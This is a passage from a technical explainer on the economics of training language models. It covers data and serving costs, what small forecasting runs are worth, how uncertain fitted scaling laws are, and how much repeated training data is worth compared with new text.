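The compute bill leaves out the cost of acquiring and cleaning text. At the prices above, training the 70-billion-parameter model costs about $1.29 per million tokens. If licensing, collecting and filtering new text costs more than that, the total cost more than doubles, and the return per dollar is less than half of what the compute figures suggest.

Text costs the same whatever model trains on it, while compute per token is proportional to model size. Compute for a 7-billion-parameter model costs $0.13 per million tokens, so the price of text is ten times as large relative to compute as it is for a 70-billion-parameter model. Suppose the developer filters web pages with a 1-billion-parameter model and keeps one page in ten. The filter uses 2 billion operations for each token it reads, or 20 billion for each token kept. Filtering then adds 5% to the compute for training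 a 70-billion-parameter model and nearly 50% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

A developer can spread the cost of a dataset over every model that trains on it. If three models of different sizes will use the new text, charging its full cost to the largest is misleading. Repeated text costs nothing to obtain, so it is a cheap substitute for new text if the model can still learn from it.

### Serving the model

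A model also costs money every time someone uses it. Processing one token takes roughly 2N operations, a third of what training on the token takes. Over its lifetime, a model that trains on D tokens and then serves S tokens needs about

6 × N × D + 2 × N × S operations.

Extra parameters raise both cost terms, but extra training tokens raise only the first, which strengthens the case for tokens in the running example. For the same reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use make the model smaller and train it for far longer, which researchers call over-training.

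According to the three-term formula, the models in the table would all reach the running example's loss of 1.937. The table also lists their compute relative to the 70-billion-parameter original.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute | Compute per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 14 billion | 7.4 trillion | 1.06 | 0.2 |
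| 7 billion | 40 trillion | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes less compute to serve than the original, and also less to train, because according to the formula the original is too large for the number of tokens it was trained on. The 14-billion-parameter model takes more compute to train than the 35-billion-parameter one, but makes up the difference after about 3 trillion served tokens. Going down to 7 billion parameters saves compute overall only after about 74 trillion more. A service with 10 million users who each process 10,000 tokens a day would reach those thresholds in about a month and about two years. Below about 2.9 billion parameters, no amount of training text is enough, because the formula's size term alone exceeds the target loss.

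The estimates in the bottom rows are rough. A run of 40 trillion tokens is 80 times longer than any that Hoffmann's team used to fit the constants, and few developers have that much distinct text. The general approach still seems sound, because Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* that small runs can forecast the loss of heavily over-trained models.

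How much of the total should go to training depends on how much serving compute extra training compute saves. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, if a tenfold increase in training compute cuts serving compute tenfold, the cheapest plan spends equally on both. If roughly a threefold increase is enough for the same saving, training should get two thirds of the total. The reasoning is the same as for balancing tokens and parameters. At the cheapest point, an extra dollar spent on training saves exactly a dollar on serving.

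In the table above, the exchange rate worsens as the models shrink. Around 14 billion parameters, a 1% cut in serving compute requires 0.7% more training compute, and the rule allocates 58% of total compute to training. Around 7 billion, the same cut requires 2.5% more, and training's share falls to 29%. So the 7-billion-parameter model is the right choice only if serving will take more than two thirds of the model's lifetime compute.

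Serving a popular model may often cost more than its final training run. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving. Final training runs were probably a small part of the $4.1 billion. If they took a tenth, roughly the share Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spent nearly seven times as much on serving as on final runs.

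Meta's Llama 3 family is a clear case of over-training. Its 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per parameter, compared with between one and two per parameter for GPT-3 and Gopher.

### What the small runs are worth

Small runs are themselves a purchase, and what they buy is information. They improve the outcome only if they lead the developer to choose differently, so they are worth paying for when

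chance of changing the decision × money saved by the change > cost of the runs.

In this example, every figure except the $1.8 million price of the doubling is hypothetical. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the extra tokens are worth $2.5 million to the business and a 30% chance that they are worth only $0.8 million. Their expected value is $1.99 million, so without more information the developer would go ahead.

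In the bad case, going ahead wastes $1.0 million, so small runs that always identified the bad case would be worth 0.3 × $1.0 million, or $300,000. Real runs are sometimes wrong. If they detect the bad case two times out of three, their value falls to $200,000. If they also raise a false alarm in one good case out of ten, there is a 7% chance that the developer cancels a purchase that would have made $0.7 million, which costs $49,000 on average. That leaves about $150,000, which is the most the developer should pay for the runs.

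The value of the small runs depends heavily on how close the decision already was. If the developer thought the tokens were worth $3 million in the bad case and $5 million in the good one, no forecast would change the plan, and even a perfect set of small runs would be worth nothing for this decision. The runs might still help with other decisions, such as choosing the model size, which uses the same fitted constants.

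Small runs can cost less than a dollar each. At the prices above, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 32 tokens per parameter costs about $590. Lourie and colleagues count a run at 34 million parameters as taking a 1,024th of that compute, so it costs about 60 cents, and smaller models cost less. Their nearly 3,500 runs at the four smallest sizes would cost around $700, and the extra phases of training they ran from each checkpoint would roughly double that.

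But those runs stop at 34 million parameters, and the running example is 2,000 times larger. Lourie's team warns against extrapolating far because when they fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it. The estimates of E varied widely from sample to sample, which caused the divergence. A developer who wants a forecast at 70 billion parameters has to pay for some larger runs too.

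*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic figure for the compute that small runs need. The team trained models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, in 160 combinations of size and mixture, to predict how loss depends on model size, tokens and the mixture of seven kinds of text. These runs took 2.5 × 10²² operations. The largest model used to test the forecasts, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 150 billion tokens, took 6.3 × 10²¹, a quarter as much. Anyone who wanted only that model would have done better to train it directly a few times.

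In the running example, the same runs look like good value. They would use about 4% of the compute of the original 1.4-trillion-token plan and cost $77,000, about half of the hypothetical $150,000 limit. The real cost would be higher, since Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, with more failed jobs, debugging and waiting. At half the utilisation, the runs would cost about $150,000, which is all the information was worth.

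A developer who only needs to estimate the value of extra tokens can skip testing different mixtures, which account for most of those 160 combinations. The cost of the small runs grows with the number of questions the developer wants to answer, but hardly at all with the size of the target run. The money at stake does grow with the size of the target run, so forecasting is most worthwhile before the largest runs.

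Experiments as a whole cost far more than this. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, are based on documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026, and the margins of error are wide. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% excluding its video models.

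Small runs for choosing a token budget were only part of the remaining 77% to 90%, which also covered basic research, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. If the running example's $1.8 million run were a tenth of an $18 million development budget, doubling the tokens would raise the total by only 10%, because the developer wouldn't have to repeat the experiments. That percentage shouldn't affect the decision, since the experiments cost the same whether or not the developer doubles the tokens. The better comparison is with another $1.8 million of experiments, which might find a way to train the same model to a lower loss on the tokens it already has.

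## How far beyond the small runs the curve can be trusted

The price of $63,000 per thousandth of loss and the advice to spend on tokens rather than parameters both depend on constants that Hoffmann's team fitted to much smaller runs. Beyond the range of those runs, only the assumed shape of the formula constrains the curve. Another formula, or the same formula with other constants, can fit the small runs just as well and predict a different loss for larger ones.

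The scaling laws from Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams predict similar losses at small amounts of compute but diverge at large ones. Kaplan's is a pure power law, so its loss keeps falling towards zero, while Hoffmann's levels off at E = 1.69. A forum post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, gives an equation for each law in terms of training compute alone. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's equations give losses of 2.96 and 3.00 at 10¹⁹ operations, 2.35 and 2.34 at 10²¹, and 1.32 and 1.80 at 10²⁶. Kaplan's curve drops below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 just past the compute of the running example.

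### Trading the floor against the exponent

The same ambiguity exists in the three-term formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Small runs give good estimates of the loss in the middle of their range and of how fast it falls there for each proportional increase in tokens. That speed is β times the token term, B/D^β, so a small β with a large token term can give the same speed as a large β with a small one. The fitted loss also stays the same if E changes to offset the difference in the token term.

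Two fits to Hoffmann's experiments divide the loss differently between E and the token term. Hoffmann's team gave rounded constants in the paper and more exact ones in its source files, including E = 1.6934 and β = 0.2849. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu's team refitted the law to 240 of the runs and got E = 1.8172, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the token term is 0.48 under the original law and 0.36 under the refit, but the refit's E is higher by about the same 0.12. Adding 1% more tokens lowers the loss by almost the same amount under both, 0.00136 under the original and 0.00130 under the refit.

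| Tokens (1-billion-parameter model) | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 2.762 | 2.765 | 0.003 |
| 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.001 |
| 100 billion | 2.355 | 2.372 | 0.017 |
| 1.4 trillion | 2.196 | 2.250 | 0.054 |
| Unlimited | 2.053 | 2.174 | 0.121 |

Only the bend in the curve distinguishes the two laws, and the bend is slight at small budgets. Besiroglu's team could read the losses off Hoffmann's figure only to within about 0.01, and changing only the random seed can shift a run's loss by more than that. A fit can't estimate E precisely until the loss has nearly stopped falling, and at 100 billion tokens, more text could still lower this model's loss by 0.2 or 0.3.

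Uncertainty about E also explains why the laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted to separate samples spread apart beyond the range of their data. It can even reverse a decision. The team compared two designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they put a network's normalisation layers. These layers keep the network's internal numbers in a workable range. The team fitted a law for each design to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked both laws at 134 million. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they trained. If each design has its own E, post-norm seems to become better at some larger size, but if the two share one E, pre-norm stays better. The team preferred pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune and partly because they trust the laws most near the data.

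Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the predictions of scaling laws can differ when the laws fit the same runs almost equally well. On an artificial set of runs, they found two laws whose total mismatch with the data was within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

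They repeated the exercise on four real sets of runs, including Besiroglu's reading of Hoffmann's data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. For each set they ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points, then searched for other laws that fit the runs at least as well as the law the procedure returned. The compute these laws predicted for reaching the same loss differed 14-fold in the set with the least disagreement and 146-fold in the set with the most.

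Some of this spread comes from poor searching. The standard procedure's score was 2% to 180% above the true minimum, so other laws could match it. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that provably gets as close to the minimum as the user asks, but with five constants, certifying the full range of forecasts would have taken too much computing. The range includes the forecast of every law that scores well enough, however odd, so it is best read as the worst case that the runs don't rule out, not as a probability.

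A wider spread of small runs improves extrapolation but doesn't guarantee that it's right. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, designs that didn't keep to a fixed set of tokens-per-parameter ratios predicted held-out models better than a design that did. Only 11 of the 24 published designs pass their test of whether a design can tell A from B. Hoffmann's passes by a wide margin, with 151 ratios between 0.04 and 341 tokens per parameter. Even so, Hoffmann's experiments produced two quite different laws.

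The choice of formula adds to the disagreement. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's idea that the gain from tokens depends on model size. On runs from Farseer, an earlier study of about 1,000 models, this new formula and the three-term one each explain more than 99% of the variation in loss. But the three-term formula's error is three times the new formula's in forecasts for bigger models, and twice as large in forecasts for more tokens. In the test farthest from the fitted runs, the two do about equally well. When fitted to an L-shaped selection of the runs, the three-term formula still explains 95% of the variation, but its error in the farthest test is six times the new formula's. A close fit to the small runs is therefore a poor guide to which formula to extend.

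### The running example with refitted constants

The table gives forecasts for the 70-billion-parameter model under three sets of constants: the rounded ones used so far in the running example, the more exact ones from the same fit, and those from the refit.

| | Rounded | Exact | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Gain from doubling the tokens | 0.0288 | 0.0255 | 0.0168 |
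| Gain from doubling the parameters | 0.0175 | 0.0178 | 0.0175 |
| Gain from 15 to 30 trillion tokens | 0.0148 | 0.0130 | 0.0071 |

Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the token term by about 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu's team found that this rounding caused most of the published law's misfit to the data. However, it accounts for little more than a quarter of the difference between the gains that the published law and the team's refitted law forecast from doubling the tokens. The rest comes from a bug in the original fitting program, which Hoffmann's team has confirmed. The program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the search stopped before it reached the minimum. After the rounding is corrected, the two laws' errors look similar on a plot, but at 1.4 trillion tokens the published law still forecasts a 50% larger gain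 from doubling the tokens.

The refit is the better guide. It matches the 240 runs significantly better than the original constants do, and it puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods. The exact original constants imply about 70. The refit's weakness is that Besiroglu's team recovered only some of the more than 400 runs, and read those from the colours of a chart.

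With the refitted constants, doubling the tokens costs $107,000 for each 0.001 reduction in loss instead of $63,000. A developer who would pay up to $70,000 for that reduction should stop at about 1.5 trillion tokens rather than 2.2 trillion, which barely extends the run. Doubling the parameters now lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the tokens, and spending the same money on 41% more of each lowers it by 0.0182, the most of the three. But the three results differ by at most 0.0014, and a larger model costs more to serve, so the case for tokens over parameters now rests on serving costs rather than loss.

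The two laws' predictions differ more at larger token budgets. The law with rounded constants predicts 1.7 times as much gain as the refit from doubling 1.4 trillion tokens, and 2.1 times as much from doubling 15 trillion, about the length of the Llama 3 runs.

Even the refit depends on which runs go into it. Besiroglu's team left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. Including them raises E to 1.89, β to 0.452 and B to 12,530, and doubling the tokens in the running example then gains only 0.011. About 2% of the runs therefore change the estimated gain by a third. Dropping them was probably right, because the target run has at least 20 tokens per parameter and Gadre and colleagues found that even models trained on 5 tokens per parameter deviated from the trend. But a developer who drops runs should also report the forecast with them included.

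### Forecasts that came out right

Some forecasts far beyond the small runs have been close to the measured results. Gadre's team trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They assumed that α and β are equal, which leaves four constants to fit. By default they fitted them to only five runs: models of 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest model again at 320. The five runs took about 100 hours in total on an Nvidia A100 chip.

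The fitted law forecast the loss of two runs to within 0.7%, though each took about 300 times the compute of the small runs. One trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, and the other trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion. The long run on the smallest model was probably very important to this accuracy, because without it every small run would have had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and the fit could not have separated the effect of more tokens from that of a larger model. The forecasts were often wrong when Gadre's team trained models on English web text and tested them on computer code.

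Before it had the result, Marin, an open model-building project, recorded a forecast of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast came within 0.2%, again from 300 times less compute, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the web page of one model in the series. Marin's runs are also one of the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found laws that fit equally well but diverge. A team can therefore pick the right law even when its small runs do not exclude others.

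The third success comes from physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained models to sort jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions, into 210 classes. They fitted the three-term formula to 136 runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, then trained five larger models, the biggest with 113 times that compute. The forecasts missed the measured losses by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. E remained unknown, since values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. This uncertainty did little harm to the forecasts because the loss, at about 0.76, was still far above any of those floors.

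All five models went through the data about 2.8 times, so they test the forecast for model size and not for extra tokens. They are still useful here, because each step from one model to the next is a purchase with a forecast gain and a measured one:

| Step in model size | Measured fall in loss | Forecast fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 35 million parameters | 0.0153 | 0.0075 |
| 35 to 67 million | 0.0031 | 0.0054 |
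| 67 to 126 million | 0.0041 | 0.0045 |
| 126 to 397 million | 0.0051 | 0.0066 |
| 16 to 397 million | 0.0276 | 0.0240 |

The forecast is half the measured value for the first step and 1.7 times too high for the second. Over the whole 25-fold range the errors mostly cancel, and the forecast is 13% too low. In these three cases, forecasts of the loss itself were accurate to within 1% over a 100- to 300-fold jump in compute, but the physics results suggest that a forecast of the gain from a single doubling is reliable only to within a factor of about two. Researchers are also more likely to publish a forecast that came true.

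### Why the loss can be certain and the gain uncertain

With the refitted constants, the floor, E, makes up 1.82 of the running example's loss of 1.97, and doubling the tokens lowers the loss by 0.017, or 0.9%. A prediction error of 0.7%, as small as Gadre's, is 0.014, nearly as large as that gain. Any part of the error that shifts the predicted loss equally before and after the doubling cancels out, but an error in the slope does not, and neither does the error from a single run that turned out unusually well or badly.

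Resampling gives a rough measure of the error in the slope. The developer draws 240 runs at random from the 240 available, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the law to that sample, then repeat the procedure many times. The spread of the fitted values gives the standard errors. Besiroglu's team repeated the procedure 4,000 times and found standard errors of 0.03 for E, 0.02 for β and 1,293 for B, whose estimated value was only 2,085.

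The error on B is very large, but B and β rise and fall together, so the curve varies much less than either constant does. Combining the two errors as if they were independent would give an interval that is far too wide. The sound method is to compute the gain from each refit and report the spread of the gains.

Without the individual refits, only a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the loss and its slope at 20 billion tokens stay fixed, the size term keeps its refitted value, and β varies by two standard errors in either direction. The forecast loss of the 70-billion-parameter model at 1.4 trillion tokens then ranges from 1.955 to 1.991, less than 1% either way. The gain from doubling the tokens ranges from 0.014 to 0.020, nearly a fifth either way, and the cost of reducing the loss by 0.001 ranges from $89,000 to $129,000.

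That interval is too narrow, since it excludes both the 0.029 from Hoffmann's rounded constants and the 0.011 from the refit with the five extra runs. Resampling shows how much the forecast varies with the runs that happen to be drawn, but it keeps the formula, the fitting program and the set of runs it draws from fixed.

Extrapolation can also go wrong without any sign of trouble. Hoffmann's team reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu's team put the power at 0.513, with an interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 runs. The original interval was so narrow because of the same program that stopped too early. Each refit barely moved from its starting point, so the results were all close together. With the wider interval, the best ratio for runs of 10²⁶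 operations or more could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The uncertainty looks larger still when a developer estimates the compute needed to reach a target loss. The curve is so flat at this scale that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. By the published constants, lowering the running example's loss from 1.94 to 1.89 takes about 4.5 times the compute, if tokens and parameters grow by the same factor. A loss forecast that is off by 0.05, or 2.6%, therefore puts the compute estimate off by a factor of about 4.5. This helps reconcile Mlodozeniec and Frei's 14-fold and 146-fold ranges for compute with forecasts that come within 1% of the loss.

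### What an honest forecast reports

For the running example, a forecast should start with the gain from doubling the tokens rather than the loss. That gain is about 0.017, with a resampling interval of roughly 0.014 to 0.020. The forecast should also list the choices that move the estimate outside that interval, such as keeping the five odd runs, which gives 0.011. It should include the gain under at least one other formula, preferably one in which the value of tokens depends on model size. If the formulas give similar gains at 2.8 trillion tokens, the choice between them matters little to the decision, but otherwise the forecast should report the range of their estimates alongside the resampling interval.

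The developer must also test the curve on larger runs that the fit did not include, and the test should resemble the purchase of more tokens. Predicting the loss of a single larger run mainly tests the level of the curve. To test the predicted gain from more tokens, the developer needs two runs at the same model size, one with twice the tokens of the other. For example, if the small runs stop at 1 billion parameters, the developer could train a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens and, in a separate run, on 280 billion.

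For that pair, the rounded constants predict a gain of 0.055 and the refit predicts 0.039. At the prices used earlier, the two runs cost about $54,000, or 3% of the cost of the original training plan. That is well below the $150,000 that the information was worth in the hypothetical decision about doubling the tokens. But the two predictions differ by less than 1% of the loss, so the test can show which is more accurate only if results vary much less than that across random seeds and the developer has tuned both runs equally well.

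A developer who makes many forecasts can check the intervals too, since about 80% of results should fall inside an 80% interval. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast how other models' test scores would develop. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores, so they were only slightly too narrow. However, the network was given data from the first fifth of each training run, which a developer doesn't have for a run that has not started.

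## When the extra tokens are repeats of data already seen

When a developer runs out of new text and trains on the old text again, the three-term formula treats the repeated tokens as new. In the running example, with the refitted constants, it predicts that a second 1.4 trillion tokens will lower the loss by 0.017, even if they repeat the first 1.4 trillion. The actual gain from repeats is smaller, and after enough passes the loss rises again.

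A training run starts repeating small sources before it has used all the text in larger ones. A run of 2.8 trillion tokens with Chinchilla's data mixture would go through Wikipedia almost seven times. Stricter filtering also makes repeats start sooner, because it leaves less text.

### Effective data

The usual correction comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, some on new text throughout and others on a smaller set of text many times over. They then replaced D in the formula with the effective data, the amount of new text that would have lowered the loss as much:

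D_eff = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15.4))

R is the number of passes, and 15.4 is a constant fitted to the runs. With one pass, the second term is zero and D_eff equals U. A second pass counts as 0.97 of a pass over new text, and each later pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes over new text, and the total can't exceed 16.4 however many times the data is repeated.

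"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" is the source of the common rule that four passes over the same data are nearly as good as new text. In its largest comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss 0.5% higher, or about 0.011, than the same model trained once on 178 billion. By the team's own constants, quadrupling the tokens with new text lowers the loss of such a model by about 0.10, so the repeats gave roughly nine tenths of the gain that new text would have.

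In the running example, the correction hardly matters. A second pass over 1.4 trillion tokens brings the effective data to 2.76 trillion tokens instead of 2.8 trillion, and the gain falls from 0.0168 to 0.0164.

The formula's weakness is that its curve can flatten but never rise. A model that sees the same pages too often starts to memorise them and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs but left most of those runs out of the fit, so the formula does not predict it.

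### What a repeated token is worth

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (September 2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly, without assuming a formula for it. For each model size, they trained a series of models on new text only to get a curve of loss against tokens. They then trained models on repeated text and used the curve to find how much new text would have given the same loss.

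For example, a model labelled as 59 million parameters was trained twice on the same 25 billion tokens. According to the curve, reaching the same loss would take 46.2 billion new tokens. The second pass was therefore equivalent to 21.2 billion new tokens, or 0.85 new tokens per repeated token. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the measured loss because the curve is flat at that point. A shift of 0.002, which is about the noise in these experiments, can move the value as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

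Their main grid covers five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, budgets of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and up to 16 passes over the data. A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. The value of later passes depended on the budget. With 5 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeated tokens fell from about 0.9 after two passes to zero after eight. With 300, it was still about 0.65 after eight.

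The two authors summarise the decline by the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter, slightly more than they measured, and 10.6 passes at 300. Model size hardly affects either number. The figures describe the average repeat, so by that point the last pass is worth less than half as much as new data.

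They also measured the cost of repetition the other way round, as the extra loss compared with training on the same number of new tokens. It follows a power law in a single quantity:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

The loss here is in bits per byte, nearly the same as bits per character, and N includes the embedding table. The loss penalty from repeating data grows with the number of repeats and with the model's size relative to the amount of unique text.

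For a second pass in the running example, z is 70 billion divided by 1.4 trillion, or 0.05, and the extra loss is 0.0008 bits per byte. At about four bytes per token, that is 0.0023 in the units used so far, which reduces the gain from doubling the tokens from 0.0168 to about 0.0145. At the planned budget of 40 tokens per parameter, the half-value point is 6.5 passes, so two passes are well below it.

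This estimate is rough because the target model is nearly 200 times the size of the largest model in the grid, and 0.0008 is below the 0.002 that Chai and Xiong treat as the smallest difference they can detect.

### Why a small model on the full corpus misleads

Because z depends on the model size N, a small model can repeat a given dataset far more often than a large one before it overfits. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. The table shows the five largest.

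| Parameters | Passes at the lowest loss | Change in loss from 1 to 16 passes (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | −0.091 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | −0.076 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | −0.070 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | +0.019 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | +0.120 |

The three smaller models, with 14 to 59 million parameters, showed no clear upturn even after 64 passes. A developer who tested repetition with a 127-million-parameter model on the full dataset would choose 15 or 16 passes, but the 2-billion-parameter model trained for that many passes would end up worse than after a single pass.

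Cody Blakeney, who researches training data, has suggested fixing this by shrinking the small run's unique text until it repeats as often as the target run's text will. Chai and Xiong tested something close to this, giving each of seven models, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 across all model sizes. On code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5 as the models grew, so estimates from small runs would still be slightly too high.

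The remedy works because shrinking the text and the model together leaves z almost unchanged. Matching the number of passes alone is not enough. If the small run makes as many passes as the target run, but with a hundredth of the parameters and a tenth of the text, it has ten times as much text per parameter and will underestimate how much repetition hurts the target run.

In the other direction, embeddings make repetition look too harmful in very small models, because they add to the parameter count that matters for z. They make up 53% of the parameters in the model labeled as having 23 million, a count that excludes them, and 15% in the 361-million-parameter model. When half of the training budget came from text seen eight times, repetition did between a quarter and a half more harm at 45 million parameters than at 1.2 billion.

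Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested a related method on a different decision, how much of a small, clean dataset to mix with plentiful web text. The clean data was 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. Their short runs used a model the same size as the target run's, with a sixteenth of the token budget. In one version they kept all the Wikipedia text, so the short run repeated it far less than the target run would. In the other they also cut the Wikipedia text to a sixteenth.

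For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the matched run's recommended share of web text was within 10 percentage points of the best share, and the unmatched run's was off by 85. The unmatched run must therefore have recommended at most 15% web text when the best share was at least 85%. The clean text looked so good in the short run because the model had seen it only a few times.

For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the matched run missed by 0.55 and the unmatched run by 0.25. This is probably because the matched run cut the text to a sixteenth but kept the model the same size, so the model overfitted sooner than it would have in the target run. This supports shrinking the model along with the text. The unmatched method also improved when Zhou and colleagues trained at several budgets and extrapolated the trend. With two budgets it missed by 0.09, but those runs used 19% of the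 target run's tokens instead of about 6%.

For the running example, a matched small run would be a 1-billion-parameter model trained twice on 20 billion tokens, costing about $740. A single comparison with 40 billion new tokens would show little, because the expected difference in loss is about 0.002 and changing the random seed can move the loss by more than 0.01. A better plan is to also train at four, eight and sixteen passes, where the gap in loss between repeated and new data is large enough to measure, and fit a curve through the results.

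These runs should all finish their learning-rate schedules, because results from partway through training can be misleading when text repeats. Chai and Xiong compared eight passes over the whole dataset with a mixture that drew half its tokens from a small subset seen 32 times. The mixture was clearly worse halfway through training but better by the end. The small runs should also repeat text in the same order as the target run. Going through each part of the dataset several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

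### Laws that include overfitting

The models behind those measurements had no weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every update. Weight decay makes memorising harder, so it changes how much repetition a model can stand. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters with the usual weight decay of 0.1, for up to 16 passes. They count every repeated token as new and then add a penalty:

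penalty = P × (R − 1) × N/U

With P = 0.023, the penalty explains 95% of the variation in loss among the runs that repeated data, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version of the penalty with four constants explains 99%.

The table applies each law to two cases. The first is the 8.7-billion-parameter model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for four passes, which finished with a loss about 0.011 higher than the model trained on new text. The second is the running example with the refitted constants, where the figures are the drop in loss from its level after one pass over 1.4 trillion tokens.

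| Law | 8.7-billion model: extra loss from repeats | Running example: fall after 2 passes | After 4 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts as new | 0 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Effective data (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| One-constant penalty (Lovelace and colleagues) | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| Power law in z (Chai and Xiong) | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
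| Four-constant penalty (Lovelace and colleagues) | 0.038 | 0.012 | −0.003 | −0.097 |

The laws predict roughly the same penalty for a second pass but very different penalties for an eighth. The one-constant penalty comes closest to the measured 0.011. The power law in z is about three times too high, as expected if weight decay protected the larger model. The four-constant penalty is the least accurate here, although it fitted its own runs best. Its fitted exponents make the penalty grow when model and text grow by the same factor, but Chai and Xiong found no such growth on their grid. This is weak evidence for the simplest penalty because it comes from one run, though that run is the largest available.

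Under that law, a second pass lowers the loss by 0.0156 and costs $115,000 for each 0.001 of reduction, compared with $107,000 for new text. But repeated text is free, so new text gives a better return per dollar only if it costs less than about $0.10 per million tokens. Even under the four-constant law, that limit is about $0.60.

Doubling the parameters instead lowers the loss by 0.0175 and needs no new text. This is a larger reduction than a second pass gives under any law in the table that accounts for repetition, but the larger model costs more to serve.

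### More passes or a larger model

Muennighoff and colleagues advise developers with a fixed dataset to put more of any extra compute into passes over the data than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues advise putting more into parameters once the compute budget is large, and they traced the disagreement to an error in Muennighoff's fit. That fit took its constants for single-pass training from Hoffmann's published results, and they explain only 71% of the variation in the single-pass losses from Muennighoff's own runs. Constants fitted to those runs explain 99%. When Lovelace and colleagues redid the rest of Muennighoff's analysis with the better constants, they again found that larger models and fewer passes were better.

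They also trained the models that each law gave for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The three-term formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes, and that model reached a perplexity of 20.4. The effective-data law gave 950 million and 7, which reached 19.3, and their own four-constant law gave 2.2 billion and 3, which reached 17.7. The gap between the first and the last is 0.14 in loss, far more than any difference being weighed in the running example. This test was close to the range of the runs used to fit their law, which probably explains why the law did so much better here than on the 8.7-billion-parameter model.

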